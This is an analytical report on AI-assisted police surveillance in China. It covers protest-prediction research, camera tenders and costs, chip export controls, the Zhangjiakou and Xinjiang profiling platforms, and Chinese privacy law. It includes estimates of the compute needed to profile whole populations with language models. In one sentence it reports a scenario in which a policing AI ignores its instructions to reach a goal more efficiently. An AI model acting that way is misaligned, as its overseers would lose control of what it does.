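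It is hard to measure whether the AI that police buy helps prevent protests. If police buy it because they have had protests, places with more AI will probably also have more protests, even if the AI is effective, so a simple comparison could make it look harmful.

Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are demonstrating elsewhere in China, and no police chief can decide where it will break. The researchers had software choose from 18 weather measurements, together with whether unrest was happening in other places that day, to find the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They then tested whether such "conducive" conditions led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their equation is:

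Unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI) + other factors

Here "AI" is the stock of facial recognition contracts from earlier quarters, and "weather" is how favourable conditions are for unrest. The most important number is c, which is negative if favourable conditions lead to less unrest in places with more AI. In one version, b was 0.92 and c was −0.23, so favourable weather had an effect of 0.92 with an average stock of police AI. With a stock one standard deviation larger, the effect was 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or a quarter less.

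AI suppressed unrest more where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras. Beraja and colleagues say that a larger combined stock of AI and cameras halved the weather's effect on unrest, though their figures imply a slightly larger reduction. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest.

Beraja and colleagues also tested other explanations, such as the possibility that well-run cities both buy more technology and have fewer protests. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies made no significant difference to the effect of the weather on protests. Neither did past unrest in the area or the career prospects of local leaders. These checks make the result much more convincing.

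The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The version that accounts for the most local differences estimates a 28% reduction, with a margin of error from about 2% to 54%. The "weather" measure also depends heavily on unrest elsewhere in China, because local weather alone did not strongly predict unrest. Police forces also chose how much AI to buy, so an unknown difference between places that bought a lot and those that bought little could explain part of the result.

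The definition of unrest is also broad. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. If police with better technology were also better at keeping protests out of the news, the database would show a fall in unrest that hadn't happened. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that they found similar results when they analysed protests, demands and threats separately. They also don't think China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

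Some later summaries claim more than the study found. IEEE Spectrum's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* reports that buying more facial recognition technology "predicts less future unrest", but Beraja and colleagues measured a weaker response to conditions that favour unrest. IEEE Spectrum's explanation, that fewer people will dare to protest if the police can easily identify them, is plausible. After buying AI, police forces hired fewer people and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs.

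Facial recognition could reduce protests considerably even if every attempt to predict them failed. A factory worker who knows that the camera at the gate can recognise him may stay at home because he fears a visit from the police afterwards. The study also covers contracts only up to 2019, so it can't show whether the language models and new cameras in Olcott's article add anything.

### When every warning looks correct

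Suppose the Fujian system warns of a potential mass incident at the factory gate, police send everyone home, and no protest takes place. The system may have prevented one, or the workers may have gathered for another reason, such as waiting for a bus.

| What the crowd would have done | If police only watch | If police send everyone home |
|---|---|---|
| Protested | Protest, so the warning was right | No protest |
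| Gone home | No protest, so the warning was false | No protest |

The two results in the last column are identical. If police dispersed 100 gatherings after 100 such warnings, a supplier could truthfully say that none became a protest, even if every warning was wrong. Questioning the crowds might help show which warnings were right, but people who had intended to protest would have an obvious reason to deny it.

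The same problem affects warnings about individuals. Police might visit the worker who phoned 40 colleagues, see that no strike follows, and record the visit as a successful prevention. Engineers may then use his case to train the next version of the model, which would flag more people like him even though no one knows what he was going to do.

The Bolivian researchers could score their forecasts because they compared them with whether roadblocks had already occurred, and nobody had used the forecasts to prevent any. Chinese police could run the same kind of test by having the system record its warnings for three months without showing them to officers, who would work as usual. Outsiders could then compare the warnings with what happened at each place, including places that got no warning. Passing patrols would still end some gatherings, but the software would not have sent them there.

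Police could also test live warnings. When a flagged gathering posed no immediate danger, they could use a computer to choose at random whether to intervene or just watch from a distance. If only three of 100 watched gatherings led to protests, the other 97 warnings were false, and police could estimate that most of the gatherings they had broken up would not have led to protests either.

A local police chief would be taking a personal risk by agreeing to watch from a distance. His superiors will want to know why he ignored a warning if a protest grows, but they will probably never hear about it if he breaks up a crowd that was waiting for a bus.

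## How far has the upgrade spread, and what holds it back?

Police forces in many parts of China are ordering AI for their camera networks, but most of the known orders are small and add to equipment the police already have. The 12 tenders that Olcott reviewed had budgets of just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district (roughly $150,000 to $1.5 million). Analysts estimate that the authorities spent 300 billion yuan on buying and installing the first generation of cameras in the mid-2010s. If each of China's roughly 2,800 districts and counties spent 10 million yuan, the total would be 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of that amount. Some places will order more than once, and cities and provinces buy their own systems, but so far the upgrade has cost much less than the original network.

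The upgrade may not stay cheap. Someone familiar with Hikvision's business told the Financial Times they expected government spending to rise rapidly, because the government has told companies to put more AI into their cameras.

### What Yaodu can buy for 5,140 yuan a camera

Yaodu, the town in Sichuan, budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 high-definition cameras with an "intelligent video analysis system", or about 5,140 yuan ($757) per camera. The cameras themselves probably account for a small part of that. In 2023 a bidder for work on a housing estate in Changzhou, in the eastern province of Jiangsu, offered a 700-yuan Hikvision camera that could detect ten kinds of event. At that price, Yaodu's cameras would cost 122,500 yuan, leaving 777,500 yuan for poles, cables, storage, software and labour.

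Those other costs can be large. Changzhou's police held bidding in December 2022 for a contract worth 15.88 million yuan, and only 28% of that went on cameras and other street equipment. The police paid nearly as much for software to share video, and another 3.5 million yuan to connect video sources from outside the force. If Yaodu divided its budget the same way, it would have about 1,440 yuan for each camera.

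That is enough for the kinds of alert in Olcott's article, but probably not for a language model in every camera. A 2024 price list for another Changzhou estate includes a Dahua lookout camera that detects people crossing a line, climbing over a fence or loitering. Yaodu's "abnormal behaviour" system may therefore add little to what housing estates were already buying then.

At Yaodu's price, 10 million yuan would pay for about 1,940 cameras. Even if all 12 of Olcott's tenders had been that large, they would have covered only about 23,000. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at 700 million, or one for every two people. Replacing servers instead of cameras reaches more cameras for the same money, so the true figure for those 12 places could be several times higher, but it would still be a tiny share of the national total. There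 seems to be no public count of cameras with the new functions.

The Datong police tender shows why such a count would be difficult. It lists a lot of Hikvision technology, but Hikvision leaves the bidding for these contracts to its distributors. The award notice may therefore name a local dealer, and a search for contracts won by Hikvision would then miss the sale.

### New software, old cameras

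Other tenders from 2026 follow the same pattern. Xuchang's police set aside 2.62 million yuan for their video search system, including the portable kit for comparing faces. The order covers five categories of equipment but no street cameras, and the supplier has 90 days to install everything.

In Shanghai, the rail and bus police budgeted 4.26 million yuan to build their part of City Eye, the city's police video system. The airport police budgeted 1.84 million yuan for a platform that sends all their video to the internal police network and connects to the city's platform. City Eye's requirements cite a Ministry of Public Security guide on making police video systems more intelligent, so some of the demand comes from the central government rather than local police chiefs.

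Police also spend a lot of money keeping existing equipment working. Police in Shanghai's Huangpu district budgeted 3.5 million yuan in 2026 to maintain and inspect their camera systems, nearly four times Yaodu's whole budget.

In *北海平安城市三期 2026—2028 年运维服务项目*, police in Beihai, a port in Guangxi, require the supplier to keep six older systems running, from red-light cameras to school security, and to expand the software that reconstructs people's routes. The software has to go from handling 3,122 camera feeds to 9,322, and from 7.7 million images a day to 24.5 million. The police cite operational needs and an assessment by the regional police department as reasons for the expansion. A force that wants a good assessment has an incentive to connect more cameras even if they don't help solve crimes.

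Some local governments rent their cameras. In Shanghai's Jiading district, the city-management centre in Zhenxin wants to lease 804 road cameras for Sharp Eyes, in a tender titled *雪亮工程-路面视频监控租赁 804 路*. The nearby town of Anting is buying an upgrade of 355 cameras as a service, in *安亭镇黄渡地区 355 路监控升级系统服务项目*. Huating, also in Jiading, budgeted 6.5 million yuan to lease a network from 22 September 2026 to 30 June 2027, or about 23,000 yuan a day. Renting avoids a large initial payment and leaves repairs to the supplier, but the town has to keep paying for as long as it uses the cameras.

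AI can also create demand for new hardware. Police in Changning, another Shanghai district, ordered roadside sensors that would supply data to a "large model" for traffic congestion. But Shanghai is one of China's richest cities, so its orders are a poor guide to what a county in Gansu can afford.

### Why not replace the cameras?

A Hikvision salesperson told Olcott that the newer AI cameras could cost up to three times as much as older equipment, and that some authorities were reluctant to replace everything. A district with 2,000 ordinary cameras would spend 4.2 million yuan to replace them all, excluding installation, if each new camera cost 2,100 yuan, three times the price of the 700-yuan model in Changzhou.

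The district could instead keep its cameras and buy recorders that can search their footage. One Hikvision model can handle 32 ordinary cameras, so the district would need 63 recorders. The trade magazine a&s China put the price of a Hikvision text-search recorder at roughly $2,000. At that price, 63 would cost about 860,000 yuan, a fifth of the cost of replacing the cameras. The comparison is rough because the magazine may have tested a different model, but the gap is large enough to explain why some authorities replace only the servers.

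The cheaper option is limited by the condition of the old cameras. Many have been outdoors for about ten hot, humid summers, and a new server can't recover details that a damaged lens failed to capture.

Olcott reports that some local governments are short of money and have delayed or missed payments for what they have already ordered. In 2024 Hikvision announced its withdrawal from five contracts in Xinjiang, and one person with direct knowledge told her that payment problems had triggered the decision. The company may also have had other reasons, since the United States had put it on an export blacklist in 2019 over its role in the region. The withdrawal doesn't mean that the cameras were switched off, but if the source is right, a shortage of money disrupted surveillance contracts even in Xinjiang, where the state has taken surveillance further than almost anywhere else.

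Hangzhou, the only early adopter that Olcott names, is not a typical city. Hikvision and Dahua are both based there, so the police have the manufacturers' engineers close by, and the manufacturers have a good reason to make the system work in a city they can show to customers. Weber calls Hangzhou China's most technologically advanced city and writes that it could track cars a decade ago and now also tracks pedestrians, cyclists and goods passing through stations and airports. The praise for the latest upgrade there comes from industry rather than the police.

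### A workaround for a divided bureaucracy

Even a well-funded force must make its systems work with everyone else's. The RAND study by Rinaldi and Mei, published on 30 November 2026, covers this problem. It examines how people in China's security apparatus understand "intelligentization" (the use of AI in internal security work), what they expect it to solve, and what the consequences might be. RAND initiated the study and funded it with a gift from the philanthropist Michael Tang and money from its own investment fund.

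Rinaldi and Mei call the turn to AI "a workaround, not a restructuring", meaning that it adds software without merging offices or changing who reports to whom. The Shanghai tenders fit this description well. The airport police and the rail and bus police each have their own budget and order their own system, which then has to connect to the city's. NetAskari describes an earlier attempt to solve the same problem, a "smart policing" drive that began in 2017 and encouraged provincial police bureaux to digitise and combine their data, but nine years later police forces are still paying to connect their systems.

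Weber expects AI to change policing much more. He thinks it can increasingly run the whole cycle of police work, from gathering information to planning patrols, and that the Party wants a system that needs very few people. Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei have begun to share data with one another, and so have Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. Together these places have about 283 million people, a fifth of China's population. Weber argues that leaders who can watch events directly on a screen will no longer depend on local officials, who may play down a riot or exaggerate a success.

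Much of Weber's essay is about what could happen. Lenovo, the computer maker, introduced a city-management system in March 2025 that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, with Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities. In Weber's hypothetical case, an officer tells such a system to prevent another protest, and AI agents identify the demonstrators, keep them off public transport for two days and message their friends. He acknowledges that police robots can't yet arrest anyone and that the police describe their machines as "digital assistants, not digital deciders". He also writes that the latest AI can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras in real time, whereas Xuchang's police asked for live analysis of at least 200.

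In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that technology gives leaders accurate information. They argue that local officials may suppress alerts when Beijing demands stability and inflate them when it demands vigilance, while suppliers overstate their systems' reliability. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument is more convincing than Weber's here, because local staff can choose where a camera points and when its alarm goes off. They also see a limit to how many people AI can replace. If staff have to check every alert, the alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive.

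Weber describes possible examples of the new vulnerabilities that Rinaldi and Mei warn of. Officers may come to rely on systems they don't understand, and a system may ignore its instructions to reach a goal more efficiently. He also expects a political problem. The Party has long tolerated complaints about local officials because such complaints deflect anger from the central leadership. If people believe that Beijing can see everything, they may blame Beijing when nobody deals with their complaints.

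Better information also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In 2024, students in Henan took up cycling through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away. The authorities had weeks to watch the rides with cameras and drones, but according to Weber they were still shocked by how popular the rides became. Officials abruptly stopped the rides in early November, after tens of thousands of cyclists had clogged the road.

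### What companies promise and what governments buy

Police officers from across China heard far bolder promises at a technology conference in Beijing in 2025, as Vivian Wang reported in *China's security state sells an AI dream* for the New York Times. One chief executive suggested that his company's software could help police understand a person's state of mind from their medical history, online shopping, dealings with neighbours and smart home appliances. A researcher from the Ministry of Public Security proposed training patrol robots to look for protest banners. An iFlytek representative said the company's software could infer that a caller was talking about a crime, even indirectly.

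Wang found it hard to tell which systems worked and which ones companies were exaggerating to win contracts. An industry group hosted the event, and many of the officers in the audience were senior enough to be valuable customers.

Olcott documents two contracts won by SDIC Intelligence, a state-owned company. One was a $2 million deal in 2024 to help the southern city of Dongguan build profiles of mobile phone users from their movements, deliveries and contact lists. The other was a $200,000 contract with a county government in the south-west for a platform to analyse people's "frequented areas, activity patterns and locations". Both systems are very intrusive, but they are designed to record where people go and whom they know, which is much easier than working out what they are thinking. Dongguan's contract was larger than any of the 12 tenders she reviewed, but its size is not evidence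 that the profiles are accurate.

Accuracy may matter less to these customers than it would to a scientist. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance can have the desired effect without being very accurate, as long as people think they are being watched. If she is right, exaggerated claims could help the police as well as the companies, at least while people believe them.

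### Do American chip limits matter?

American export controls have little direct effect on the cameras. The October 2023 rules rated a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the number of bits in each operation, and restricted any chip that scored 4,800 or more. The Hikvision cameras in the Changzhou police contract use a chip that does two trillion operations a second. If these are eight-bit operations, as is usual for cameras, the chip scores 16. Hikvision's chip supplier, Fullhan, is also Chinese.

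Profiling a whole population with language models takes far more computing power. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so:

Operations per day = people × tokens per person × 2 × parameters

Suppose the police collect 1,000 tokens of new records about each person every day, about a page or two of text. For a city of ten million people, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 10⁷ × 10³ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²¹ operations a day to process them. An A800, the kind of Nvidia chip that Geedge had, can do about 10¹⁹ a day at 40% of its top speed. The table shows how many A800s this case and three others would need, using the two sizes of model that Shanghai's police want for emergency calls.

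| | 7 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| City of 10 million | 13 | 185 |
| All of China | 1,800 | 26,000 |

A rich city could therefore profile its residents with a small model on a few servers, even under the export controls. For the larger model, cost is also an obstacle. A city of ten million, about the size of Dongguan, would need 185 chips. If each cost $10,000, they would use up nearly all of Dongguan's $2 million contract.

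Video needs much more computing power. Running the small model on a 1,000-token clip every minute from each of China's 700 million cameras would take about 1.3 million A800 chips.

Some evidence suggests that the controls have held back more ambitious plans. Geedge's researchers complained of a chip shortage in 2024, and several speakers at the Beijing conference acknowledged that the American restrictions made their work harder, though they promised to find Chinese alternatives. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, so even 4% of its output would be far more than the 26,000 A800s in the table. But the police would have to compete for those chips with Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. The controls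 are therefore more likely to delay the largest profiling schemes than to prevent them.

Anthropic's paper argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones and "the best models enable automated repression at scale". Anthropic thinks the gap in computing power is widening, but worries that Chinese companies will keep up anyway by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones. The Decoder's summary of Olcott's article instead presents the scenario as a warning about what could happen if the gap in computing power keeps closing.

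Anthropic wants the United States to stop all three, and says on its website that it supports "strict export controls" on advanced chips. It competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the paper's timing "no coincidence". Anthropic is therefore not a neutral judge of the remedy, though none of this makes its warning wrong.

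Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He shares its concern about surveillance but rejects the choice between only two futures. He argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take decades to spread through an economy or an army, whereas Anthropic expects armed forces to adopt new AI capabilities within weeks. Older technologies may be a poor guide to how quickly models improve, given how fast AI has advanced in 2026, but a better one to how quickly police forces change, since many are still linking platforms and renting cameras.

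Washington has since acted on the data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule will make little difference at first to police forces that keep their files on their own servers, but it could slow down the Chinese companies whose models they use.

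## Who gets flagged, and what can they do about it?

Early in 2026 Marc Hofer, a cybersecurity researcher in Amsterdam who used to report from China, found his photograph on an obscure police website for tracking foreigners in Zhangjiakou, a skiing area near Beijing that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. According to NDTV's *China's Digital Gaze*, his passport number and an old mobile number appeared beside the photograph.

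### What the Zhangjiakou platform held

The platform's dashboard showed more than 700 foreign residents in the city. OODA Loop's *How China Keeps Tabs on Foreigners*, which reproduces part of a New York Times report, adds that the platform had entries for nearly 12,000 people in total, including fugitives, people from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and more than 300 foreign journalists.

Hofer, who publishes as NetAskari, describes the journalists' files in *Sharp Eyes* as a full set for those based in Beijing around 2021, with photographs like those officials take for visa renewals. None of the journalists lived in Zhangjiakou, so he thinks the list was mainly meant to warn police when one of them arrived.

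The designers wanted to combine many sources. An officer could look up a traveller's train carriage and seat number, hotel stays and hospital visits. The system also took in photographs from the face-scanning ski-pass gates. It had a field for petrol purchases, perhaps because the authorities fear that protesters will set themselves on fire. Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, adds that the system logged whether somebody often went to "petition areas", where people take complaints to the authorities.

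The platform also drew graphs of who meets whom, based on how often cameras filmed people together. Such a graph could link strangers who wait for the same bus every morning and miss friends who only talk on the phone. But it could work well against a reporter who visits the same farmer three times. The police could then phone the farmer instead of following the reporter, and Hofer told Zheng that the police no longer need to send two or three cars.

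The platform was a demonstration without live data, and some of its functions were placeholders. Everyone had the same risk level, 63%, so the platform is not evidence that the police could score foreigners meaningfully. The passport details are real, which suggests that whoever built it had access to government records.

It is harder to tell whether the movement records are genuine. Sophia Yan, formerly the Telegraph's China correspondent, found 78 sightings of herself at one junction, along with visits to supermarkets and underground stations, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). These records may well be genuine, since the system also showed acquaintances of Hofer's who had recently skied in Zhangjiakou, but a demonstration can mix real and invented entries.

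### The list in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which drew on a similar mix of data, to decide whom to investigate. Officials then sent many of those people to detention camps. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a German security company reverse-engineered a November 2017 version of the app that officials used to communicate with the platform. The researchers couldn't log in, so they learned what officials were supposed to do with the app but not how the central system worked.

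The platform used data from cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters and petrol stations, and from devices that record the phones and computers within range. Officials added what they learned on home visits, such as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. Much of the software seems to have followed simple if-then rules.

Suppose a woman fills up her brother's car. Equipment at the petrol station reads the number plate and scans her identity card. She isn't the registered owner, so the platform prompts an official to find out why. The official picks a reason from a menu and decides whether the police should investigate further. For unusually high electricity use, the menu includes "renovation" and "farmer".

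Other grounds for suspicion included using WhatsApp, staying abroad "for too long" and often avoiding the front door. Kang (2025) reports in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation, that administrators often scored people on a 100-point scale. They deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur, so a 30-year-old Uyghur would lose points for age and ethnicity alone.

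ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, obtained secret bulletins about how officials used the results. In one week of June 2017, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons". Officials put 15,683 of them in camps and formally arrested another 706, together about two-thirds of the list. They could not find some of the others, and some had died, but other people were still using their identity cards.

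Some people were on the list because of errors. Kang describes emails in which engineers rushed to fix a software bug so the authorities could release hundreds of people the system had classed as high-risk. When a former police officer checked people's identity cards, he found that cameras had often misidentified them. But Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, said officers were told that "computers cannot lie" and that the platform's targets were "absolutely correct".

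In many other cases the software did what its designers intended. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. One woman was listed because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. The system had recorded the calls correctly, so better technology would not have helped her.

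The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions on the list, but did not accuse even these people of committing or planning violence. Human Rights Watch concludes that the vast majority of the people on the list had done nothing illegal.

Officials were supposed to assess each person before detaining them, but this gave little protection because the outcome depended on what the officials wanted or feared. One official told Human Rights Watch that his area had arrest quotas, and that he and his colleagues ended up arresting people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later they grew tired of the work and faked many of the checks. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask, "You didn't go anywhere?" and record that everything was fine.

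China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication" and denied that any detention camps existed. It described the sites as training centres set up to prevent terrorism, and said Xinjiang had not had a terrorist incident for three years. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it does not target any ethnic group. However, specialists who examined the documents for ICIJ judged them authentic. Even if attacks stopped, that wouldn't show that the platform had picked the right people, because the authorities were holding up to a million people by credible estimates.

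Xinjiang is an extreme case, but a system with the same name has been built elsewhere. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the state-owned company behind the Xinjiang platform built an IJOP system in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for 281 million yuan. It is unclear how the authorities use it.

### Who counts as a key person?

Police elsewhere in China are more selective, and their starting point is usually the list of key persons. Chinese police commonly work with seven categories:

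- people suspected of links to terrorism
- people thought to threaten social stability
- people involved with drugs
- fugitives
- people with serious criminal records
- people with mental illness whom police consider likely to cause harm
- persistent petitioners.

A fugitive is listed because of a warrant, which a court or prosecutor could check. Several other categories depend on a guess about the future, or on what officials find inconvenient.

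Petitioning is legal, but complaints that reach Beijing reflect badly on local officials, so they have a strong reason to stop them. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in the eastern province of Jiangsu who have been fighting the seizure of their land since 2009. The government receives details of their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to reach Beijing about 20 times in a few years, and men have often seized them before they could leave. According to charges against members of the family, stopping their "abnormal petitioning" cost about $37,000.

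A forecast that the Yangs will try to go to Beijing again would probably be right, because prediction can work quite well for a family that keeps doing the same thing. But the police are predicting a complaint rather than a crime. The Chongqing patent that would score petitioners as high risk for staying at home is based on the same assumption, that a person with a grievance is a danger.

Migrants attract attention because they live away from the place where their household is registered, as hundreds of millions of people in China do. The Xinjiang app prompted officials to question people who had moved into or out of an area. Vivian Wang reported that companies at the 2025 police technology conference in Beijing promoted products for watching migrant workers and petitioners. One firm offered door locks that detect when someone without permission to live in a flat enters it, and meters that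 flag abnormal electricity use, both of which a relative staying for a week could trigger.

People with mental illness are on the list because police fear violence. Olcott reports that experts link the recent street attacks to a mental health crisis worsened by the weak economy and the pandemic lockdowns. That link gives police another reason to watch this group. But most people with a mental illness never attack anyone, so a diagnosis is a poor way to find those who will. Flagging people by diagnosis could also do harm, because they may avoid seeing a doctor if they expect it to bring the police to their door.

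Police flag ethnic minorities for political reasons. The authorities associate Uyghurs and Tibetans with separatism, and the police system in Hunan counted members of minorities on the same screen as former convicts and drug users. A Uyghur student in Hunan cannot leave the minority category by changing her behaviour.

The lists may also grow beyond these groups. Shanghai's tender for analysing emergency calls includes labels such as "heavy drinker", which could apply to anyone a caller mentions.

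### Three sets of rules

When Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the Xinjiang app, China had no general data protection law. It now has one, and in 2025 the authorities added two sets of rules that apply directly to cameras.

The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2021) took effect on 1 November 2021. Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only when they are necessary for public security, and requires prominent signs. Operators may use the images only for that purpose unless the people in them separately consent to another use. This prevents a shopping centre from using its security cameras for marketing without that consent, but it hardly limits the police, since nearly everything they do counts as public security.

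Under Article 24, a person can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights, and can refuse a decision made only by automated means. But if software ranks a thousand people and an officer approves the ranking with a click, the police can argue that the officer made the decision and that the right to refuse does not apply.

The law applies to state bodies under Article 33, and Article 34 limits them to the information they need for their legal duties. But under Article 35 they don't have to tell people their information is being processed if telling them would interfere with those duties, and a watchlist is the obvious example.

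The State Council's *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025) govern the cameras themselves. Premier Li Qiang signed the regulations on 13 January 2025, and they took effect on 1 April. Xinhua's *China tightens public security camera management for privacy protection* (2025) presents the regulations as a way to protect both privacy and public safety.

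Some of the rules are clear and useful. Article 8 bans cameras in hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets and changing rooms. Article 16 requires operators to record who looked at footage and why. Article 17 requires them to keep footage for at least 30 days, then delete whatever has served its purpose. Article 20 requires state bodies to follow legal procedures when they obtain footage, and to take no more than they need for their duties.

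But Article 2 defines the systems as ones that collect, transmit, display and store images. None of the 34 articles mentions AI, watchlists, risk scores or false alarms. The regulations cover where a camera may point and who may watch the recording, but have no specific rules on software that flags people in it as abnormal. It is also unclear whether the duty to delete footage covers an alert or a list of numbers that software has made from it.

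The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* jointly with the police ministry. They are dated 13 March 2025 and took effect on 1 June. One of the two signatories is Wang Xiaohong, the police minister, who has been pushing for more police technology. Article 5 requires organisations to tell people why they are processing their faces and how long they will keep the data, unless another law removes that duty. Article 9 requires them to assess the risks beforehand, but not to publish the assessment.

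Article 10 gives people an alternative when an organisation wants to check their identity by scanning their face, for example when they enter their own housing compound. It doesn't help a passer-by whose face a street camera compares with a watchlist, because nobody has asked that person to prove their identity. Article 13 allows facial recognition equipment in public places if it is necessary for public security and there is a clear sign. Article 2 exempts research and the training of algorithms, so the rules don't restrict the use of people's faces to develop new systems.

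### What a flagged person can ask for

Suppose a station camera mistakes a nurse for a woman on a watchlist, and the police add the sighting to a file. The nurse has several rights on paper:

| What she wants | Rule | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| To know that she was on camera | Article 26 of the data law; Article 13 of both sets of 2025 rules | The sign doesn't tell her about the match |
| To see the footage | Article 21 of the video regulations | She needs the operator's consent, and a reason to do with someone's life, health or property |
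| To see her file | Article 45 of the data law | Police can refuse if the file is confidential or if telling her would hinder their work |
| To correct the file | Article 46 of the data law | She has to know about the mistake |
| To have a decision explained | Article 24 of the data law | Police can say that an officer made it |
| To complain | Article 25 of the video regulations; Article 17 of the facial recognition rules | Police may be investigating themselves |

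The right to complain about facial recognition is one of the stronger ones, because the department that receives a complaint must deal with it promptly and tell the person who complained the outcome. If an organisation refuses someone's request to see or correct their personal data, Article 50 of the data law lets them sue.

Her chances depend a lot on what the police do with the match. If they fine or detain her, they have to issue a formal decision, and she can ask for a review or go to court. If they only stop her for ten minutes at every station, there may be no decision to challenge, and she might not find out that the delays have a common cause.

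Enforcement is especially weak against the police. A business that puts a camera in a changing room risks a fine of up to 20,000 yuan. Police who break the video regulations face correction by a higher office, internal discipline or, if they have committed a crime, prosecution. Article 24 puts the police in charge of inspecting the camera systems, including those they use.

The Yangs went to court, and in June 2015 a judge ruled that the seizure of their land was illegal. Within weeks, police had rounded up hundreds of human rights lawyers across the country, and officials told the family the judgment was being overturned. A person who keeps complaining after losing a case may also end up on the list of petitioners.

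In Xinjiang, Human Rights Watch found no formal way for people to learn what the platform held about them. A man it calls Alim learned he was on a list when an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre. He pointed out that the police had released him and he had been able to go anywhere for a week. An officer told him they updated the list every day, and agreed that he had better stay at home.

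### Criticism from Chinese law schools

Some Chinese legal scholars have also criticised predictive policing in officially approved journals. In *大数据预测警务的运作机理、风险与法律规制* (roughly, "How big data predictive policing works, its risks and its legal regulation"), Chen Yongsheng (2024) of Peking University's law school accepts that it has made police much better at solving and preventing crime. But he sees two main risks: the data may be wrong, incomplete or out of date, and errors and discrimination in the algorithms are hard to avoid or correct. The China Law Society's journal published the article, and the Ministry of Justice supported it with a research grant.

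Chen proposes three controls. First, he wants procedures for collecting and processing data, to keep its quality high. In Shanghai, these could require police to check a neighbour's claim that someone drinks heavily before it affects a score, and to remove it after a certain time. Second, he wants a system for reviewing the accuracy and risks of algorithms. This would fill a serious gap in the tenders, which set targets for speed but rarely for how often the software may flag the wrong person. Third, he wants rules on when police may set up and use predictive systems at all, to protect citizens' rights.

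*The Logical Approach and Risk Regulation of Predictive Policing*, by a scholar at Southeast University in Nanjing, warns of discrimination and the abuse of power, and calls for full protection of people's right to a remedy. It also proposes naming a regulator for the algorithms in advance and deciding who is liable when something goes wrong. But it centres regulation on collective interests and potential victims, which could justify flagging many harmless people to protect one victim. Neither proposal would end predictive policing, and their effectiveness depends largely on whether the reviewers would be independent of the police.

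Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It still allows software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, and it does not ban forecasts about places.

### Safety, efficiency and control

Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Olcott that the philosophy behind China's surveillance is becoming "more comprehensive". The Zhangjiakou platform fits that description because its designers wanted data on ski passes and petrol purchases as well as police records. The purchases that Olcott reviewed are less certain evidence of this, because a town that orders 175 cameras may only want to catch thieves. But once the cameras are connected to other systems, their footage can be used for other purposes too.

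Hikvision has a point when it replies that its products automate routine review. An officer who can find a lost child's red coat by typing a sentence saves hours of watching recordings. The company also says it designs its products to "record the objective, real world", but an alert for "abnormal behaviour" is a judgement as well as a record, because someone had to decide what counts as abnormal.

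Manual review has also protected people by accident, because the police have too few staff to watch everyone. Software that does the routine part reduces the work of following a petitioner as much as the work of searching for a lost child.

Officials emphasise safety, and some of the benefits are probably real. Olcott reports that the networks have helped to improve road safety and the response to fires and floods, though she gives no figures. Companies at the Beijing conference talked about stopping identity fraud and finding missing children, who, like other people who need rescuing, usually want to be found.

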